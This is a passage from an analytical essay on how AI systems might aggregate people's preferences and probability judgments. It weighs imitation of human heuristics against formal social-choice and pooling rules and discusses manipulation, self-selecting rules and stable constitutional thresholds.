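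A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Suppose three evaluators rank three replies A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Most of the Swiss planners who saw this pattern chose B, while Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all pick A. Researchers could have an AI give B to some groups and A to others, then ask each evaluator whether they accept the reply and, separately, whether they accept the rule. They could then explain the strongest objection to the rule and ask again. Evaluators who got B would hear that a majority preferred A, and those who got A would hear that two evaluators ranked it last.

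A similar test would work for probabilities. If two advisers with separate evidence both say 60% and the prior is 50%, an AI that averages would report 60% and one that uses the multiplicative pool would report 69%. Participants could choose between the two systems at the start, again after an explanation of why two separate pieces of evidence should raise the estimate above 60%, and again after seeing both systems' records, including their mistakes.

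## The arguments for imitating people and for following the recommended rules

Even if tests showed that people accept reply B and the rule behind it, a developer would still have to decide how much acceptance matters compared with accuracy or resistance to cheating. Some arguments favour having an AI imitate the way people combine judgments, others favour the recommended rules, and a third position leaves the choice to the people affected.

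### Why an AI might imitate people

One argument starts from acceptance. For the five evaluators it would favour B, which most people choose when they settle other people's preferences.

1. *An AI should apply a rule to people only if they accept it.* This is plausible for conflicts about what people want. It is much less plausible for facts, because a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs the right answer more than a rule they like. Supporters can limit the premise to conflicts of value, but then the argument no longer covers probabilities.
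2. *The way people combine judgments shows which rules they accept.* But the people who chose B in experiments were deciding for strangers and had nothing to lose themselves. People may also use a method only because they can do it in their heads. Supporters can reply that a choice in a concrete case is better evidence than a survey answer about an unfamiliar rule. That is true, but asking the people who live under the rule would be better still.

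So common practice is a reasonable default for conflicts of value, until somebody asks the people affected.

A different argument treats people's choices as evidence about which rule is right.

1. *Axioms rest on intuitions.* Moore and colleagues observe that decision theorists rely on intuition, and even a kind of aesthetic judgment, when they set axioms, and that philosophers often defend a rule with one imagined case. This isn't true of every recommended rule, though. An operator can check against past drafts whether extremizing improves forecasts, whatever anyone's intuitions are.
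2. *Ordinary people's intuitions are evidence too.* Theorists can object that most people have never considered what their choices imply, for example that somebody could make B win by submitting a worse copy of it. But theorists have considered such implications for decades and still disagree. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, and they arrived at different rules.
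3. *People's choices reveal their intuitions.* Choices also reflect misreadings, slips in arithmetic and the wording of the question, so the evidence is better when many people choose the same way in differently worded cases.

This argument is stronger when people have a reason that the axiom leaves out. Most Swiss planners who had favoured the compromise option dropped it once the unpopular third option disappeared from the rankings. Under Arrow's independence condition, this was a mistake. But the third option's place in the rankings was a sensible clue to how strongly the workers felt, so the planners' choices count against the condition. The students who ignored how rare a genetic trait was had no comparable reason, so their answers give us no cause to doubt Bayes' rule.

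The remaining argument for imitation concerns performance when data are poor.

1. *Elaborate rules depend on quantities that the AI must estimate*, such as each reviewer's accuracy.
2. *With poor data, errors in those estimates cost more than a simple rule loses by ignoring them.* This is why simple averages often match weighted ones. It stops being true once the AI has enough past answers to check, and a company with a long record on each reviewer may well have enough.
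3. *People's heuristics are simple in the right way.* Simplicity alone doesn't show this. Keeping your own first estimate is even simpler than averaging, and usually less accurate. Supporters can reply that people know many heuristics and are fairly good at picking one that fits the situation.

### Heuristics as approximations

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop a version of that reply into a proposal for AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people should settle conflicting interests by the agreement they would reach if they bargained under fair conditions. Working out that agreement can take more time and information than anyone has. In their account, people approximate it with easier methods, which they choose by weighing effort against accuracy, and AI systems should do the same.

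Bringing people together to negotiate, as a citizens' assembly does, takes the most effort. An AI could instead simulate the negotiation from what it knows about each person's interests. It could also consider what would happen if everybody followed a proposed rule, or add up benefits using weights that people agreed on earlier. Applying a stored rule, such as not interfering with other people's property, takes the least effort.

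Stored rules can fail in unusual cases. In one of Levine and colleagues' examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but on New Year's Eve all the neighbours have been invited to a party and agree to let it run late. An AI that applied the ban would end the party, while one that simulated a negotiation would let it continue.

Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)].

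Here Δuᵢ is person i's gain from the arrangement the method selects, compared with not cooperating. C(m) is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value. The product of the gains is the Nash product. Under this proposal, an AI should therefore use human heuristics only as low-effort approximations to a recommended rule, and should drop any that approximate it badly.

Subtracting a penalty for computing time also makes the choice of method depend on the units used for each person's gains, a problem the Nash product avoids on its own. Suppose a quick method gives a product of 20 with a penalty of 1, and a slow method gives 24 with a penalty of 8. The quick method wins by 19 to 16. If we record one person's gains in units a tenth of the size, the products become 200 and 240, and the slow method wins by 232 to 199. Somebody therefore has to decide how much computing time a given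 gain is worth.

Levine and colleagues tested the trade-off between effort and accuracy on four language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the AI must decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague. Following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer in half the cases. In the rest, breaking the rule would benefit everyone concerned.

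Models told to apply rules wrote little and did very well on the easy cases, but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. When told to choose between these two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, models were highly accurate on the easy cases while writing less, and they simulated a negotiation more often on the hard ones.

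However, the researchers wrote the answer key to match the contractualist ideal, and their negotiation prompt instructed models to look for the same mutual benefit that defined a right answer. Someone who thinks an AI should never open a protected file without permission would reject much of that key. The experiment shows that models can save effort on easy cases, but not that contractualism gives the right answers. It also doesn't test heuristics on poor data. To simulate a negotiation, an AI has to know roughly what people want, and if nobody has asked them, more computation won't supply that information.

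### Why an AI might follow the recommended rules

For factual questions, the main argument is about accuracy.

1. *Where there is a correct answer, an AI should use the rule that gets closest to it.* Reviewers might want equal influence even over facts. But that would be little comfort to a patient who took a dangerous dose because the less accurate rule approved it.
2. *The recommended rules get closer than human heuristics do.* They do so only with the right inputs, which an AI often lacks.

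For the draft with three assessors and a prior of 0.5, the better estimate of the probability that it is unsafe may be 0.98 if their evidence was separate, or 0.79 if it was shared. An AI that wrongly treated shared evidence as separate would expect 2% of such drafts to be safe, when 21% actually were. The AI also needs to know whether the assessors are calibrated, because the calculation assumes that they are.

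Averaging doesn't avoid this problem, because it treats the evidence as shared. An AI that is unsure whether the evidence was shared can weight the two answers by how likely each case is. If it thinks there is an even chance that the evidence was separate, it should report about 0.88, halfway between the two answers. The even chance is a guess, but the AI can improve it using records of past drafts.

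The objection is harder to answer for preferences. Calculating the utilitarian sum requires comparing benefits between people, and no record of past decisions will show whether one user's 9 out of 10 means as much as another's. Better data can make a rule for combining judgments about facts more reliable, but a rule that adds up benefits will always depend partly on a moral assumption about how to compare them.

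Another argument for the recommended rules appeals to people's own standards.

1. *Some habits are mistakes by the standards of the people who have them.* A student who averages two test results wants the right probability and gets the wrong one.
2. *People disown these mistakes once they see them.* This is a prediction, and there is little direct evidence for it. In Larrick and Soll's second experiment, participants undervalued averaging less often when its benefit was easier to see, which is encouraging. The prediction is less safe for preferences. If we showed planners that they had chosen B only because C was in the rankings, they might reply that C told them something useful.
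3. *An AI should follow the judgments people would keep, not the habits they would drop.* But somebody has to decide what to show them. A good explanation of the Borda rule might persuade people to choose B, and a good explanation of the Copeland rule might persuade them to choose A. Explaining both would be fairer, although the order might still matter.

The last argument concerns scale.

1. *A system that serves millions of people meets the same kinds of conflict repeatedly, and people can learn how it responds.*
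2. *Inconsistencies and loopholes therefore do more harm than they would in one person's decisions.* Once someone finds a way to exploit the system, thousands of others can copy it.
3. *The recommended rules are consistent and hard to manipulate.* This is only partly true. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no reasonable voting rule is completely safe from dishonest rankings, and Borda is easy to exploit with near-duplicates. A program can also apply a human heuristic with perfect consistency. Supporters can reply that theorists at least know which attacks each rule resists, whereas nobody has such guarantees for a model trained to copy human choices.

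Consistency is a reason to fix a rule in advance, and the risk of manipulation is a reason to prefer one whose weaknesses are known. Keeping the rule secret would not reliably prevent manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to misreport if they don't know the rule or one another's preferences, but they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. People also can't accept or reject a rule that is kept secret from them. When feedback is collected online, one person can open several accounts, and a rule that counts every account equally gives the most influence to whoever opens the most.

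### Correcting people's judgments

An AI that ignores people's mistakes has to distinguish them from people's values. In a 2017 paper, Conitzer and two colleagues asked how to "remove bias, prejudice, and confusion" from people's judgments before models of those people vote (quoted in Conitzer, 2023). By 2024, Conitzer and colleagues were questioning whether there are true values for such corrections to recover.

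Suppose a user always picks the shorter of two replies. The user may value brevity, or may value thoroughness but be too impatient to read long replies. A developer who corrected for impatience would give this user longer replies, which would be right only if the user values thoroughness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, in general, behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, even if we prefer simpler explanations. Nor can it rule out that people consistently act against their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, there may be no settled preference to recover until somebody asks the question.

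A developer can still have good grounds for some corrections, because they can talk to people as well as observe them. Ana, the reviewer who approved medical advice because she underestimated its risk, could learn the true figure and change her own label, so the developer would not have to guess at her hidden values.

Corrections can also remove information. Conitzer and colleagues mention work by McElfresh and others on how people can become indecisive about who should receive a donated kidney. A person may be unable to choose because both patients have equally good claims. If so, the developer should record the indecision rather than treat it as noise and try to infer a hidden preference.

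Conitzer and colleagues' worry about abuse is the most practical one. A company whose reviewers object to a profitable feature could call the objections bias, and the reviewers would struggle to prove otherwise. A partial safeguard would be to keep the original judgments, publish the corrections, and use a correction only if the person whose judgment it changes approves it.

### Manipulating the aggregated values

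There are many other ways to influence the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts them by the part of the process they affect. Standing concerns whose values count, measurement concerns how the designer learns those values, and aggregation concerns how the system combines them. (This is Seth Baum, not Slavkovik's co-author Kevin Baum.)

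| | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the people it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Stop opponents from taking part, or even kill them |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Spread propaganda or force people to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Group people so that some votes count for less | Does not apply |

A rule that resists dishonest rankings doesn't protect against a designer who lists all the ethically defensible rules, works out which one gives the desired result, and adopts it. For the five evaluators, a designer who wants A can cite Condorcet and one who wants B can cite Borda, without either saying anything false. Choosing the rule before anyone sees the rankings would help, unless the designer can predict them.

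Some ways of influencing people's values, such as education, are good. Baum argues that designers need an ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't take it from society's combined values because those values depend partly on which standard the designers use.

### Letting the people affected choose the rule

A developer might ask the people affected to choose between human practice and theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which the people with a stake in an AI system negotiate standards for its particular role. People could then choose one rule for a medical assistant and another for a writing tool.

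But if people disagree about which rule to use, they need another rule to choose it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) credits Buchanan and Tullock (1962) with first raising this problem for constitutions. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that whatever rule a society uses to choose its constitution, we can ask, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Another vote doesn't settle this, because that vote also needs a rule.

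Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the regress in AI covers more than the voting rule. Before the system can consult anybody, designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Democracies face the question of standing too, as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers can't leave such questions to the AI, because it needs an initial method of consulting people before it can find out whom they want it to consult.

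The starting point can strongly affect the result. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive may learn to go fast, which suits them but causes more pollution for everyone else. Future generations will have no say unless designers include them from the start. Baum and Slavkovik add that handing moral questions over to society only moves them into the design of the process, where they are often harder to see.

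Baum also finds a tension between two reasons for consulting people: they deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and large groups get better results. Judging which results are better requires a standard, and taking that standard from the group's own views would be circular. The problem is smaller for factual questions, because events can show whether the group was right.

The regress is a serious problem in practice when the people affected are divided over which rule to use, which is also when the choice of rule matters most. If nearly all of them prefer the same rule, almost any way of consulting them will select it.

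### Rules that would choose themselves

A rule that selects itself might seem to end the regress. To test whether a rule does so, we assume that people care only about results and therefore rank the available rules by the options those rules would select. We then apply the rule to these rankings and check whether it comes out first.

For the five evaluators, Copeland picks A and Borda picks B. Three evaluators therefore prefer Copeland and two prefer Borda. With only two candidates, Borda follows the majority, so it selects Copeland instead of itself. If we add a third rule that would pick C, the evaluators rank the three rules exactly as they rank the three replies, and Borda selects itself. So whether Borda passes the test can depend on whether the list includes a rule that nobody would want to use.

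Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, showed that among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous first choices, only dictatorships select themselves when used to choose among rules, whatever the rankings and the rival rules.

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko consider this test too strict because it includes absurd rivals. They allow only rivals that never pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers. This excludes the rule that picks C, since all five evaluators prefer B to C. But with a varied enough list of such rivals, the only rules that pass are dictatorships and an odd variant of them. The variant discards every option that all the voters rank below some other option, then picks the remaining option that one particular person likes least.

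If we only require that a rule select itself in the case at hand, several conflicting rules may qualify. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | C, A, B, D |
| 6 | D, B, A, C |

Borda picks A, and B is the majority winner. Plurality picks D, which has the most first places. A runoff between D and C, the two options with the most first places, picks C. Because each rule picks a different option, the voters rank the rules just as they rank the options, and each rule selects itself when used to choose among the four. Supporters of any rule could say that the voters would choose it, so self-selection can't decide between them.

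These results depend on the assumption that people judge rules only by the outcomes they produce. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy in which people value rules for their own sake, so that someone might reject a dictatorship even if they would benefit from it. If people accept procedures in this way, they could agree on a rule while disagreeing about what it should pick.

### Rules that stay in place

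We can also ask whether a group would use its current rule to replace that rule. In California, school bonds needed a two-thirds majority until 2000, but a simple majority of voters could change this requirement. A proposal to lower it to 55% then passed with 53.4% of the vote. Barbera and Jackson study such changes for rules that require a fixed number of votes to approve a proposal. People in their model don't yet know what the proposals will be, but they know how likely they are to favour change and want to be on the winning side as often as possible.

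Barbera and Jackson find that in many societies no single rule of this kind would last. For example, suppose a group has five members who form their views independently. Three reformers each favour two thirds of proposals, a moderate favours half, and a conservative favours a third.

| Votes needed now | Who would vote to change this | New number they would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All five | 4 |
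| 4 | Reformers and moderate | 3 |
| 3 | Reformers | 2 |
| 2 | Moderate and conservative | 3 |
| 1 | All five | 2 |

In every row, the members who want a change have enough votes under the current rule to make it. The group could keep switching between two votes and three.

A separate rule for amendments solves the problem. If ordinary decisions need three votes and changes to the rule need four, the three reformers can't lower the threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that some stable pair of rules always exists. But they don't claim that a stable pair is a good one, and somebody still has to choose the first pair.

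Their model gives everyone an equal vote, whereas *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) lets groups take votes away. Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Each gets their way 69% of the time. Any three of them could vote to exclude the other two, and each of the three would then get their way 75% of the time.

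Gafni proves that under these assumptions only a dictatorship is safe from every such change, if people with nothing to gain or lose might vote either way. In other settings, any reasonable rule can last if people share suitable expectations about future proposals. People who look ahead may also refuse to exclude others if they expect to be excluded next.

A developer who lets people choose the aggregation rule should therefore make it hard for them to change who takes part. Otherwise the first majority could exclude everyone else.

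### Twenty reviewers with one source

Suppose twenty reviewers all rely on the same article and put the probability that a medical claim is true at 0.8. Another reviewer, who has read a separate study, puts it at 0.2. If the prior is 0.5 and each source points the right way 80% of the time, the two sources cancel out and the right answer is 0.5.

| Method | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
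| Multiplicative pool, treating all 21 reviewers as independent | Over 0.999 |
| The formula that best fitted how people judge a jury's votes, (20 + 1) / (21 + 2) | 0.91 |
| Linear pool with equal weights | 0.77 |
| Multiplicative pool, counting the article once | 0.50 |

An AI that imitated people might give 0.91 if it treated the reports as a jury's votes, or 0.77 if it averaged them. Both are too high, but a recommended rule that wrongly assumes the reports are independent does even worse. The same rule gives the right answer if the AI knows about the shared article.

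The AI can partly work out from the reports whether the reviewers share a source. If the twenty reviewers had used separate sources, all twenty would agree only about 1% of the time. Suppose an AI starts out 90% sure that the sources are separate, and the only alternative is that the twenty share one. After seeing all 21 reports, it should be about 94% sure that the twenty share a source, and put the probability that the claim is true at 0.53. The AI can therefore make up for most of what it didn't know by being suspicious of so much agreement, but it still needs to know how reliable the sources are.

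Counting the article once gives the lone reviewer as much influence as the other twenty combined, which violates the anonymity condition. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might relax anonymity when some evaluators influence others, though they leave open how far democratic norms apply to AI feedback. There seems little reason to keep anonymity for a factual question, because the reviewers are there to provide evidence.

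Letting people choose the rule helps less here. If the 21 reviewers voted on the rule and each wanted their own view to win, the twenty would choose equal weights. The patients who will rely on the answer would presumably prefer an accurate rule, but voting for a rule doesn't make it accurate. They could more usefully decide who should check the sources.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

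Suppose 51 users get a benefit of 6 from reply A and 5 from reply B, while 49 users get 1 from A and 9 from B. A majority prefers A. The total benefit is 355 for A and 696 for B, and the Nash product and maximin also favour B. The recommended rules therefore differ only in whether they use the sizes of the benefits or just the rankings.

An AI that imitates people would give different answers depending on what it knows. People who saw only rankings of two options nearly always followed the majority, while those who knew the size of each benefit usually avoided leaving a group with almost nothing. This difference seems reasonable and suggests that an AI should ask how strongly people feel before imitating anyone.

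Asking people to rate replies gives them an incentive to exaggerate. If all 100 users learn that the system adds up ratings from 1 to 10, each can give 10 to their favourite and 1 to the other reply. A then wins by 559 to 541, so the sum gives the same result as a majority vote. The sum protects the minority only if people rate honestly or lose something by exaggerating.

Without a limit on the ratings, the sum has the opposite problem. Suppose 99 users rate A at 6 and B at 5, and one user rates A at 1 and B at 200. The sum favors B because of that one user's rating. Moore and colleagues note that critics call this fanaticism. The Nash product favors A, but it is vulnerable to very low ratings, since a single 0 for A would reduce A's product to zero. Moore and colleagues avoid this in their own comparisons by allowing no benefit below 1.

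If the 51 and the 49 instead choose the rule themselves, the result depends on how and when they choose. If they vote after learning their own preferences, the majority chooses majority rule, because it gives the 51 the reply they want. If they choose by total benefit, they select the utilitarian sum. If they choose before knowing which group they will be in, with an equal chance of being any of the 100 users, each expects a benefit of 3.55 under majority rule and 6.96 under the sum, so all of them should choose the sum. But people in a lasting minority, such as speakers of a less common language, usually know which group they will be in.

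Some of these conflicts don't need a collective answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends splitting up between two restaurants so that nobody has to eat somewhere they really dislike. If A and B differ only in style, the assistant can give each user the reply that user prefers. It can't do this when one policy must apply to everyone, such as a policy on whether to help with something that might harm other people.
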